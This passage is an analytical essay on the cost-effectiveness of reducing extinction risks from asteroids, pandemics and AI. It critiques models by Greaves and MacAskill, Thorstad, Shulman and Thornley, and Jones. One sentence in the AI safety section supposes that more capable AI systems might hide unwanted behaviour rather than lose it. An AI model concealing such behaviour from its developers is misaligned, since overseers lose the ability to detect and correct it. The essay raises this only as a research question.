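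They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for about a million years, so *L* is 10¹⁶ years of life. Saving a year of life then costs $0.125 to $5 using the survey, $31 to $1,600 using the laboratory assessment, and $18 to $50 using the power law.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that the $250 billion figure doesn't affect their main comparison, between preventing extinction and preventing smaller biological attacks, because the same programme does both. But that figure and the assumed 1% reduction in risk both matter when a donor compares biosecurity with malaria nets.

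### Lives saved per $100

Greaves and MacAskill used the laboratory and power-law estimates to put the risk of an extinction-level pandemic at one in 22,000 over the next century. They kept the $250 billion cost and the 1% relative cut. For AI, they wrote that no hard quantitative evidence existed. They assumed a 0.1% risk this century of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent it in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise occur. They considered the 0.1% figure highly conservative because expert estimates tended to be 1% to 10%.

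The next table gives the absolute reduction in risk per $1 billion implied by their assumptions, and the number of lives they estimate $100 would save if the expected number of future people is 10²⁴, 10¹⁸ or 10¹⁴. The smallest number counts only ten billion lives a century on Earth for a million years.

| Spending | Absolute cut per $1 billion | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
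| Spaceguard Survey | 1 in 200 million | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Remaining ten-kilometre asteroids | 1 in 360 billion | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemics | 1 in 550 million | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI | 1 in 100,000 | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $100 spent on malaria nets saves 0.025 lives. If there will be 10¹⁴ future people, further asteroid detection saves far fewer lives per dollar than nets, and pandemic work saves slightly fewer. Spaceguard saved more, but nobody can fund it again. Of the options still open, only AI work beats nets. It saves 4,000 times as many lives per dollar, but it has the least evidence behind it. It also removes about 5,500 times as much risk per dollar as pandemic work. Neglected problems may offer opportunities this good, but the gap here comes from assumed numbers.

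Round numbers of this kind can get reused for other risks. The essay *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* assumes that $25 billion would cut biological risk by 1% in relative terms. It uses the same figure for nuclear war because its author knew of no estimate of that risk's tractability. The essay discloses this, but a reader who saw only the resulting cost per life could easily mistake it for a finding about nuclear policy.

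Funders set their own thresholds for how much risk a grant must remove per dollar to be worth making. Vasco Grilo collected several and found a median of 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar, or about 0.02 percentage points per $1 billion. The thresholds were for existential risk, and he assumed the people who supplied them would give similar values for extinction. At that rate, removing a 20% risk entirely would cost about $920 billion if returns never diminished.

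A threshold reflects what funders hope to get for the last dollar they spend, not a measured effect, and they can apply it only by guessing how much risk each proposed grant would remove. The median is about 22 times Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI and about 120,000 times their figure for pandemics. Part of the difference arises because Greaves and MacAskill wanted conservative numbers and because the $250 billion programme doesn't specifically target extinction. But nobody has results from past grants that could show which figures are closer to the truth.

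### What Thorstad's corrections do to the price

All these estimates also depend on how much of the future a donor's money would save. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that longtermists overestimate this by confusing cumulative risk with per-century risk and by ignoring background risk and how populations change. He later published a version in *Ethics* as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

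Thorstad's example of confusing cumulative with per-century risk is Bostrom's claim that cutting risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. Bostrom assumes that humanity could last another billion years and multiplies the 10¹⁶ lives in that future by the cut. This works only if the cut applies to the total risk over the billion years. Thorstad points out that even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving that long requires an average risk of only about two in a million per century, which is about a hundred thousand times lower than the 15% to 20% that many longtermists estimate for this century.

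Ord replied in an online discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that the donor's programme doesn't have to cause this enormous fall itself. He suggests that a one-in-a-million chance of the risk falling for other reasons would be enough. He notes that the nautilus family has survived for about 500 million years, so very low risks do occur in nature. He is right that the programme doesn't have to cause the fall, but one in a million seems too low to support Bostrom's figure. If a billion-year future had only that chance of happening, Bostrom's cut would save about a hundred expected lives in it rather than a hundred million. Ord's own estimate of the chance is much higher, and a future in space could also contain many more people.

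Background risk is the risk from everything the programme doesn't address. Preventing a pandemic secures a million more years only if nothing else kills everyone first. Thorstad reworks the biosecurity estimate with a constant total risk, *r*, of which a part, *b*, is biological. Ten billion people live 10¹² years of life in a century, so a 1% relative cut in biological risk gains:

cut in every century = 10¹² × 0.01*b* ÷ [*r* × (*r* − 0.01*b*)] years of life

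cut in this century only = 10¹² × 0.01*b* ÷ *r* years of life

Dividing $250 billion by these gains gives the cost per year of life:

| Basis of the risk estimate | Original | *r* = 20%, every century | *r* = 20%, this century | *r* = 1%, every century | *r* = 1%, this century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | $0.13–$5 | $50–$2,000 | $250–$10,000 | $0.25–$5 | $25–$500 |
| Laboratory research | $31–$1,600 | $12,500–$625,000 | $62,500–$3.1m | $31–$1,600 | $3,100–$156,000 |
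| Power law | $18–$50 | $7,100–$20,000 | $36,000–$100,000 | $18–$50 | $1,800–$5,000 |

The upper prices in the survey row are mostly ten times Thorstad's, because his working paper misstates the lower survey estimate as 0.005 instead of 0.0005. At a total risk of 20%, adding background risk makes a year of life about 400 times as expensive. Confining the risk reduction to this century multiplies the price by another five, or 2,000 in total. At a total risk of 1%, adding background risk alone changes the price very little, but confining the reduction to this century multiplies it by 100. Most of the prices for a reduction confined to this century are far above the figure Thorstad uses for comparison, which is about $100 per year of life for the best global health programmes.

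Thorstad seems to misread Millett and Snyder-Beattie when he says that they assume a cut in risk in every century. Their $250 billion buys one century of protection, and *N* is the number of catastrophes in one century. The columns for a cut in this century are therefore the fairer comparison, and they differ from the original estimate only in how long humanity lasts afterwards. A million years of expected survival corresponds to a total risk of about one in 10,000 per century, which is Ord's estimate for natural risks alone. Millett and Snyder-Beattie therefore implicitly assume that the danger from human inventions will soon nearly vanish.

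If that happened only partly, the cost would be somewhere in between. Under the power law, with two dangerous centuries at 20% and a later risk of 0.1%, a year of life would cost roughly $220 to $630. That is above Thorstad's benchmark, but the cost could fall to the benchmark if the programme cut the risk by a few per cent instead of 1%.

Ord thinks assuming that the risk stays high is more contentious than assuming that humanity will last as long as a typical species. He adds that even a one in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would make a million years an underestimate of humanity's expected lifespan. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5% to 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. If survivors of this century had a 5% chance of lasting a million years and otherwise faced a constant 20% risk, the price would fall to about a hundredth of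 Thorstad's figure. When a commenter asked why the essay used 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, its author answered that it was a subjective judgement.

Thorstad notes in a footnote that *N* and *L* are strongly inversely related, since a world with more catastrophes has a shorter expected future. Estimating them separately can therefore overstate the value of prevention, as multiplying the averages did in the example with risks of 20% and 0.1%. Ord would have liked to read more about this relationship.

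Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that a future population that might reach 10⁵² would still be very large after corrections of a few orders of magnitude. But a constant risk per century reduces larger futures by a larger proportion. Thorstad calculates that a 20% risk per century reduces an estimate of 10³⁶ lives in the Milky Way to 4 × 10²⁵. The reply works only if there is a reasonable chance that the risk will become very low, which is the point in dispute in the debate about the time of perils.

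### How many people will there be?

Thorstad's remaining correction is to how longtermists estimate future population. They often estimate how many people a planet or galaxy could support and assume that about that many will live there. Demographers instead study how many children people have. Thorstad cites projections that the world's population will peak at no more than 11 or 12 billion by 2100 and then decline. If fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, he reports, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if no catastrophe wipes out humanity.

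Thorstad doesn't apply this to the biosecurity estimate, but the effect is easy to work out. Thirty billion lives of 80 years contain 2.4 × 10¹² years of life, about a 4,000th of what Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume. The power-law cost per year of life would therefore rise from $18–$50 to roughly $74,000–$210,000. Multiplying this factor of 4,000 by the factor of 2,000 from background risk and the one-century cut would double-count, because both corrections remove the same distant centuries. If the population shrinks by about a fifth each generation, most future births happen in the next few centuries, and humanity might well survive that long even at a constant 20% risk.

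Thorstad doubts that high-fertility groups will eventually reverse the decline, because fertility is falling in those groups too, children often don't keep their parents' norms, and such groups would need many centuries to become a large share of the population. He also doubts that technology will help much, since birth rates fell even as washing machines and disposable nappies made raising children easier.

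Ord accepts that the number of people a place could support is probably a poor guide in many situations, but he still thinks it is better than extending present trends for millions of years. He would add permanent decline as one scenario among several, and he expects this to change the average very little. He is right about the arithmetic, since even someone who is 90% sure of permanent decline should lower the expected number of future people by only about a factor of ten. The price would then be about $180 to $500 using the power law, before any correction for background risk.

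Thorstad also tests the optimistic case of space settlement, using a model from Tarsney's *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. The model compares spending $1 million on a sure gain of 10,000 healthy years of life with spending it on humanity's survival over the next thousand years. If people later spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, survival is the better buy as long as extinction risk stays below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad thinks settlers would more plausibly stay at each star for a thousand years, until their new home became crowded, and in that case the risk has to be below about 0.15% a century. People who think extinction risk is high today therefore have to explain why it would fall that low, even if humanity settles space.

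### What does AI safety spending achieve?

Thorstad's corrections also weaken the case for AI work, but that case starts from a much larger figure. With ten billion lives and a constant 20% risk per century, surviving this century is worth 50 billion lives. Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions then imply 0.05 lives saved per $100, about twice the figure for malaria nets. This result depends on their stipulation that $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes. If it prevented 0.1%, nets would save five times as many lives per dollar as AI work.

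More recent work hasn't replaced the 1% figure with a measurement. Jones (2025) assumes a returns curve for spending on AI risk and calculates how much to spend if that curve is right. The 1% figure also comes from a time when the field was tiny. Greaves and MacAskill wrote in 2021 that the only major foundation focusing on the problem spent under $30 million a year on it. As the field grows, the next billion dollars should achieve less, unless the tools improve.

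There is some evidence that the tools are improving. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers (AI systems that do research themselves) had mitigated ten target alignment failures, cases where an AI system behaves in ways its developers don't want. Results like this are better evidence than an assumed percentage because experimenters can observe the behaviour before and after a change. They suggest that researchers can make progress on parts of the problem, perhaps cheaply.

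To estimate how much the remedies reduce extinction risk, a donor would need to know how much of the risk comes from failures like these ten. She would also need to know whether the remedies still work in more capable systems, which might hide the behaviour instead of losing it, and whether developers would have found the remedies without her money. Suppose that such failures account for 10% of the risk, that the remedies have a 50% chance of working in future systems, and that there is a 20% chance that developers would not have found them without her. The remedies would then cut extinction risk by 10% × 50% × 20%, or 1%, in relative terms. If each of the three factors were a third as large, the cut would be about 0.04%. All of these numbers are invented, and an experiment on current systems can't determine any of them.

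### Measures that may raise the risk

Uncertainty about how much safety programmes reduce risk matters more because some may do harm. If a measure lowers an existing risk, *r*, by a fraction *f* and creates a new risk, *h*, the net absolute reduction is *f* × *r* − *h*. The measure helps only if *r* is above *h* ÷ *f*. A measure that does harm when the existing risk is low can therefore be useful when that risk is higher, even where the formulas for constant risk give no advantage to working on larger risks.

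Asteroid deflection shows how easily *h* can be the larger term. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, undiscovered ten-kilometre asteroids add about one in 15 billion to the risk of extinction this century, so even a perfect deflection system couldn't reduce the risk by more than that. Building the system would make extinction more likely if the chance that somebody would use it to send such an asteroid at Earth and kill everyone were higher than one in 15 billion, and nobody can confidently estimate a chance that small.

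Deflection may still be worth developing for other reasons. In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into the moonlet Dimorphos and changed its course, but no deflection system is ready for use, as The Washington Times (2026) reports. A system for moving small asteroids could protect cities and would be a poor weapon for causing extinction, because moving a ten-kilometre asteroid is much harder. Telescopes don't carry this weapon risk, since they give warning without moving anything. Developing deflection also isn't urgent, since NASA says that no known asteroid over 140 metres has a significant chance of hitting Earth in the next hundred years. The National Academies' *Optimal Approaches* concludes that no definition of the "optimal" way to develop deflection would satisfy everyone.

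Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that AI safety measures could backfire. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so she would probably die instead of breaking a few bones. Similarly, they suggest, a safety measure may delay an AI system's first serious failure until the system is powerful enough to do far more damage.

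Cappelen and colleagues present a puzzle based on the premises that a failure will happen sooner or later, that a more powerful system is expected to do more harm when it fails, and that safety measures raise the system's expected power at its first failure. Given those premises, leaving out the safety measures has the better expected outcome. Cappelen and colleagues examine three kinds of reply.

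Optimists argue that failure is not inevitable, because safety may improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or equipment, that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction, and that failure could occur if the danger outpaces safety even briefly. These are good reasons to doubt that the risk will ever be zero, but failure may still be avoidable if the risk keeps falling fast, as it does in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model.

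Other replies accept that some failure will happen. Mitigators would limit the damage, much as a net would protect the climber. Holists object to judging a measure by the first failure alone. People may learn from a failure, and a system may do a lot of good before it fails. Delay can also be valuable in itself, as in Ord's constant-risk model.

The holists' objection seems the most damaging, because more failures can follow the first. Suppose that without a safety measure the first failure kills 10,000 people, while with the measure it comes later and has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion. If we count only first failures, leaving the measure out seems much better. But if developers would carry on after the early failure, and a later one would then have a 50% chance of killing everyone, leaving it out costs 4 billion expected deaths instead of 800 million. Cappelen and colleagues' argument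 works best if a small early disaster would make people stop or change course, but their premises don't guarantee that.

The argument also applies to some measures more than others. A method that makes a system reliable enough to sell may speed up the release of more powerful ones, so a donor who funds it should include that effect in *h*. A method that limits what any system can do when it fails is closer to the climber's net. Cappelen and colleagues also acknowledge that if damage has a maximum, the argument holds only until a failure could cause that much damage. Once a system is powerful enough to cause extinction, delaying its failure no longer makes the outcome worse, unless something worse than extinction is possible.

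## Does the case hold if only people alive today count?

Most of the value in models of humanity's future belongs to people who haven't been born. Some readers may deny that it is a loss if those people never exist. Others may agree that it is but doubt that voters will pay to avoid it. Both may want to know whether preventing catastrophes is worth the money if only people alive today count.

If only people alive today count, surviving this century lets them live out their lives, so later risk hardly matters. If they have 40 years left on average, a constant extinction risk of 20% a century shortens that by less than two years. Raising the constant risk from 0.2% to 20% reduces the value of survival by about 4%, compared with a factor of 100 in Ord's model.

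A given relative cut in risk is therefore worth about a hundred times more at the higher risk level, as in the $1 billion programme example, which also counted only people alive now. But with only 8 billion lives at stake, the case for a programme depends heavily on how much it reduces the risk.

### What a government would pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Shulman and Thornley apply the test that American agencies use for road safety and pollution rules. The test depends on the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value is $10 million. The agencies estimate this value mainly from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs.

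Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the total is about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. On these figures, an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

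Some of these inputs may be too high. Ord's figure for AI covers all existential catastrophes, including a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive. Shulman himself expects a nuclear war to kill fewer people than the cited study estimates. But the 3% figure excludes pandemics that kill billions without ending humanity's prospects.

The proposed spending is less than $400 billion over ten years. Shulman and Thornley itemize about $320 billion of it, including $300 billion for pandemics. Of that $300 billion, $122 billion would fund a network to monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. Efforts to reduce nuclear and AI risk would each get up to $10 billion, although AI accounts for more than half of the estimated risk.

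They assume that the whole package would reduce the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which is a relative cut of about 5%. The rest is arithmetic:

- An American's chance of dying in a catastrophe that kills 5 billion of 9 billion people is 5/9, so the cut saves about 181,500 of 330 million American lives in expectation.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
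- If all the benefit arrives after ten years and the discount rate is 7% a year, the present value is $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, so the benefit to them is $517 billion. The package therefore passes a cost-benefit test even if later Americans are left out. If it cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley think is more realistic, the benefits to all Americans would be over 20 times the cost, assuming a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate.

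The benefit in this calculation depends on how much the package reduces the risk, not directly on how large the risk is. If the risk were half as large and the package still reduced it by 0.1 percentage points, the benefit would still be $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley support the assumed reduction only by asking readers to imagine all the ways the world might be, given the evidence, and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the assumption easier to understand but adds no evidence for it.

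The conclusion holds even if the assumption is somewhat too generous. On the conservative values, the package is worth its cost to people alive today if it removes about 0.08 percentage points, or 4% of the decade's risk. On the more favourable values, it needs to remove about 0.03 percentage points. A relative cut of 1%, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed for extinction-level pandemics, would be too small in both cases. The result also depends on the value placed on a healthy year of life. At $100,000 per year, the original cut is worth $412 billion, which barely covers the cost, and at $50,000 it is worth half that.

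The pandemic measures have better support. Shulman and Thornley point out that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion and that pandemics this bad happen about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. This argument assumes a 20% relative cut in the risk of pandemics on the scale of COVID-19, but it requires no estimate of the risk of unprecedented events.

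### Why leave the distant future out?

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism but think democratic governments shouldn't base policy on it. Many citizens reject its premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. The premise also justifies excessive sacrifices. A government that accepted it might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, or pay scientists large salaries to avoid slightly risky research, and voters would remove that government.

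They also argue that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. The best measures against AI and pandemics already pass the cost-benefit test, and further measures would add less because each measure reduces the risk that the others could remove. If there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, the total risk is 1%. If safer research halves the first chance and early detection halves the second, either measure alone removes half a percentage point, but adding the other removes only another quarter of a point.

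Returns in this example follow an exponential curve because each measure still removes half of the remaining risk. The gap between ordinary and longtermist policy therefore depends on how much risk remains after the government funds everything that passes the ordinary test. If the package removes 0.5 points, about 1.35 points of the decade's risk remain. Shulman and Thornley may be right that this remainder is expensive to remove, but they have no data on it.

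Refuges where a few people could survive a catastrophe are an exception to the overlap. They save few present lives but could prevent extinction. Shulman and Thornley would fund them from what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. An average of $5 per American would raise $1.65 billion a year. This approach counts the future, but only as far as people alive now care about it.

### Jones's rule for AI risk

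Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the same value of life and calculates how much to spend on the risk from AI. In his model, people can consume their income or spend some of it on safety. The best split is the one at which the last dollar does equal good in both uses, which gives:

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = elasticity of risk × remaining risk × value of life

Here *s* is the share of GDP spent on safety, and 1 − *s* is the share left for consumption. The value of life, measured in years of consumption, is about 180 at $10 million a life and $56,000 of consumption per person a year. As a cautious first estimate, Jones takes an elasticity of 0.01, meaning 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% in relative terms. With a 1% risk, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

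The elasticity changes with spending, so the full model needs a returns curve. Jones uses an exponential curve with a floor:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*Nx*)

- δ(*x*) is the risk of extinction that remains when each person spends *x*.
- δ₀ is the risk with no spending, 1% in the baseline.
- φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, half in the baseline. The floor is (1 − φ)δ₀.
- *N* is the number of people, so *Nx* is total spending.
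- α is how effective the spending is.

Because α is hard to judge intuitively, Jones sets it by asking what share of the removable risk would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on reducing it. He calls this share ξ and sets it at one half, so spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The risk arrives once, after *T* years of spending (ten in the baseline), so α*N* = −*T* × log(1 − ξ), which is roughly ξ*T* when ξ is small.

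The baseline answer is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. At that level, the elasticity is 0.275, the remaining risk is 0.67% and the value of life is about 103 years of consumption. The value of life is below 180 because people will be ten years older when the risk arrives, because Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, and because giving up consumption makes each remaining dollar more valuable. The product of these three numbers is about 0.19, which corresponds to a share of about 16% of GDP.

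| Change from the baseline | Share of GDP | Removable risk eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 80% |
| Only a fifth of the risk removable | 5.9% | 33% |
| Four fifths removable | 20.8% | 76% |
| Less effective spending (ξ = 0.2) | 7.2% | 15% |
| More effective spending (ξ = 0.8) | 12.5% | 87% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 44% |
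| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 76% |

Halving either the risk or the value of life gives the same 8.3%, because the result depends only on their product. A higher risk always justifies more spending, as it should if only present people count.

The best share of GDP to spend is highest when spending is moderately effective, because ineffective spending achieves little and very effective spending soon removes most of the risk it can. At ξ = 0.8, spending 12.5% of GDP eliminates 87% of the removable risk, so another dollar has little left to remove. Jones's baseline of 0.5 is almost exactly at the peak, so assuming either higher or lower effectiveness lowers the best share.

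### When the model recommends spending nothing

If the first dollar spent on safety does less good than a dollar of consumption, the best amount is zero. With no spending, the curve falls at a rate of α*N*φδ₀, so the condition for spending nothing is:

α*N* × φδ₀ × value of life < 1

The second and third factors together give what people would pay to remove all the removable risk. After discounting and ageing, the value of life is about 120 years of consumption, so Jones puts the payment at 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 0.6 of a year's GDP. Using his approximation for α*N*, the condition becomes:

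ξ × *T* × willingness to pay < 1

The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, which is above 1, so some spending is worthwhile. If either φ or ξ is five times smaller, the left side falls to 0.6 and the best amount to spend is zero. If the risk is ten times smaller, at 0.1%, the left side is 0.3 and the best amount is again zero. Without the approximation, the baseline gives about 4.2 instead of 3, but each of the same three changes still brings it below 1.

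Under Jones's formula, optimal spending therefore drops from 5.9% of GDP if a fifth of the risk is removable to zero if only a tenth is. This sharp drop comes partly from the formula's exponential curve, whose starting slope depends on a guess about how much risk spending a whole year's GDP would remove. If people use the cheapest measures first, the first few billion dollars could be far more effective than the curve implies, and some spending could be worthwhile even where the formula gives zero.

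### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

The calculation also seems to contain a units mistake. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP in total. But Jones values removing all the removable risk at 0.6 of a year's GDP, and the recommended spending would remove only two thirds of that risk, so it would cost more than the benefit is worth.

The likely cause is that the formula includes the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the cost of only one. The *T* in α*N* multiplies the effect by ten, while the value of life is still measured against one year's consumption. In his introduction, Jones does divide by the number of years, so a willingness to pay of more than a year's GDP becomes spending of 5% of GDP a year over two decades.

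Charging for all ten years has the same effect in the formula as making the risk ten times smaller, and at a tenth of the baseline risk the best amount to spend is zero. A simpler calculation gives a similar result. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP costs about $85,000 per person and lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million.

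So the baseline doesn't support any spending, let alone 15.8% of GDP. The large percentages apply at risks ten times higher, with 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 5% and 15.8% at a risk of 10%. Some surveys of AI researchers have median estimates in this range. The abstract of Jones's (2025) chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, keeps the main claims, including that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. The main change is that the risk may arrive over "the next decade or two" instead of the next decade.

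The case could also hold at a 1% risk if tractability is higher. In Jones's baseline, the first $1 billion lowers the risk by about one in 9 million, which saves 38 American lives in expectation at $26 million each. Shulman and Thornley's package saves American lives at $2.2 million each. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that $1 billion would lower the risk from AI by one in 100,000, which works out to about $300,000 per American life. The last two figures easily pass the government's test, which Jones's figure fails.

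If each $1 billion removed 1% of the remaining removable risk, as Greaves and MacAskill's assumption suggests, the ideal budget at Jones's 1% risk would be about $470 billion over ten years, or around 0.15% of GDP a year. It would eliminate about 99% of the removable risk. More effective spending makes the case for action much stronger, but it also makes the ideal budget much smaller than Jones's.

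### What ten million simulations add

Jones allows for uncertainty by running the model 10 million times with random inputs. Each input is equally likely to take any value in its range: 0% to 2% for the risk, 0 to 1 for φ, 0 to 0.99 for ξ, $5 million to $15 million for the value of life, and 5 to 20 years for the period. The average recommended spending is 8.1% of GDP. The recommendation is zero in 33.1% of runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. The average rises to 18.4% if society gives some weight to one future generation the size of the present one. If the risk can be as high as 10%, the average is 20.7%.

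The number of runs makes these averages precise but doesn't improve the inputs. Spending 1% of GDP is justified under 65.1% of the assumed combinations, but that share is a probability only for someone who considers all those combinations equally likely.

Uniform distributions also make small values rare. Only one run in twenty has a risk below 0.1%, whereas someone unsure of the order of magnitude, who spread her belief evenly across orders of magnitude from 0.01% to 2%, would put about a 43% chance on a risk that low. Only one run in five assumes that a year's GDP would remove less than about a fifth of the removable risk. Jones has no data that favour a uniform distribution over one with many more low values, although his upper limit of 2% on the risk is cautious.

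The simulations also draw the inputs independently, but if the risk from AI is high because the problem is hard to solve, high values of δ₀ would tend to come with low values of φ and ξ.

A government also has to choose one budget without knowing which run describes the world, so it should average the benefits of each budget over the runs, rather than average the budgets that are best in each run. With the cost counted for every year, the first dollar returns about 52 cents on average across Jones's distributions. If the risk can be as high as 10%, that average rises to about $2.60. At this level of effectiveness, the case for spending on AI risk therefore depends on the risk being well above 1%, even when the other inputs are uncertain.

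### Is extinction the sum of eight billion deaths?

Both calculations treat a catastrophe as many separate deaths. Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of all individuals. The extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs reflects the fear of dying while family, friends and country carry on. Extinction would end those too, so people might pay more to avoid it, even if we count only people alive today. A few philosophers, however, think extinction isn't bad at all.

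The usual values of a statistical life are also estimated from small risks, often around one in 10,000 a year. Shulman and Thornley's package lowers each American's risk by about one in 1,800 over a decade, close to that range. Jones applies the same value of life to a much larger risk, one in 200, that could be removed. People who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 risk couldn't all pay $50,000 to avoid one fifty times larger. Jones's model partly allows for this because each further cut in consumption reduces welfare by more.

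Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, compares the official value of life with what governments have paid to prevent extinction. She estimates that about $3 billion of American spending on asteroid defence halved a yearly risk of 2.4 in a million. Over ten years, that would save about 4,000 expected American lives at roughly $0.75 million each, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark. To explain the gap, she suggests that people may care less about extinction than the sum of deaths implies, that they may struggle to judge tiny probabilities, or that countries may wait for others to pay.

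Chevalier's figure is probably too low. About 40% of the 2.4 in a million comes from asteroids that could destroy an American city, and she counts such a strike as if it killed everyone in the country. Leaving out these asteroids raises the implied value to about $1.2 million. She also assumes that the spending halved the risk from the largest asteroids, which nobody can yet deflect. Even a corrected figure would reflect what governments chose to pay, which may have been the wrong amount.

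Treating extinction as a sum of deaths can also justify risking it. Jones found in an earlier paper that if AI raised growth to 10% a year, fairly cautious people would accept at most about a 2% chance of it killing everyone. If AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, the same people would accept about 25%. As with the selfish person in Growiec and Prettner's model, only the total risk of dying matters. This weakens the case for delaying AI, because people who would have lived to receive the cures may die waiting, but it doesn't weaken the case for safety research that doesn't delay the cures.

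### Could society use the money?

One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying that the right figure is "way bigger than anything we're spending now." Shulman and Thornley estimated that less than $100 million a year was being spent on reducing catastrophic risk from AI when they wrote. Raising that to $100 billion would take ten doublings. Training researchers and building institutions takes years, so the early money might buy much less than Jones's smooth curve implies.

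Society can also reduce risk by giving up economic benefits. When Jones writes that the United States "spent" 4% of GDP on COVID-19, he means it produced less because people stayed at home. Society could similarly release AI systems more slowly or give up some uses of them, and no laboratory would have to absorb the cost. But Lashkari objects that the costs of fighting COVID-19 were well defined, while it is less clear what investment against AI risk would involve. Most proposed safety measures would also affect AI development, so their cost includes lost benefits that Jones's model keeps separate.

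For comparison, Lashkari puts American spending on climate change at about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP, so a rich country can spend this much on a long-term danger. With climate change, though, engineers know how to build wind farms and can measure their effect on emissions. In his August 2025 slides, Jones concludes only that spending a third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion, is straightforward to justify, and then asks which strategies would work.

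A country that paid this much would also protect people in other countries. Shulman and Thornley count only American lives in their test but assign the full cost to the United States, so cooperation could justify more spending. On their conservative figures, a measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points would fail the test for the United States alone, but it could pass for a group of countries that shared the cost. Chevalier worries that countries will find it harder to cooperate on AI than on asteroids, because a country that held back AI development for safety would give up immediate profits, and others could respond by developing AI faster.

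## Is preventing extinction a better use of money than the alternatives?

A programme that saves lives cheaply may still be the wrong choice if the same money would do more good elsewhere. The usual reason for giving priority to preventing extinction is Parfit's point that the survivors of a smaller catastrophe could rebuild.

Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, later a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, dispute the assumption that a population recovers its numbers after any catastrophe that leaves survivors. They accept that a good life is worth the same whenever somebody lives it, and that most lives lie in the far future.

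### The long-term value ratio

Suppose the world's policymakers have a fixed budget for averting bad events and want to save as many people alive today as they can. Each event would kill a share *s* of present people, and would reduce the total number of present and future people by a share *l*. The next dollar spent against an event lowers its probability by *t*, which is tractability in absolute terms. Returns diminish, so *t* falls as spending on the event rises. Alexandrie and Eden's argument then has four steps:

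1. The next dollar saves an expected share *t* × *s* of present lives.
2. If *t* × *s* is higher for one event than for another, policymakers can save more people by moving money to it. They stop when *t* × *s* has the same value, λ, for every event.
3. At that point, *t* = λ ÷ *s* for every event.
4. A donor who counts all lives equally gains *t* × *l* from the next dollar, which is λ × *l* ÷ *s*.

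Because λ is the same everywhere, the donor only has to compare *l* ÷ *s*, which Alexandrie and Eden call the long-term value ratio. Extinction kills everyone alive and prevents all future births, so *l* and *s* are both 100% and the ratio is 1.

If policymakers have divided their budget well, a donation will lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills 10% of people by ten times as much as it would lower the probability of extinction. If the population would then stay 10% smaller forever, the catastrophe would destroy a tenth as much of the future as extinction would, so the two causes are equally good uses of the donation. If the population would recover and the loss would be only 1% of all present and future lives, preventing extinction is ten times as good a use.

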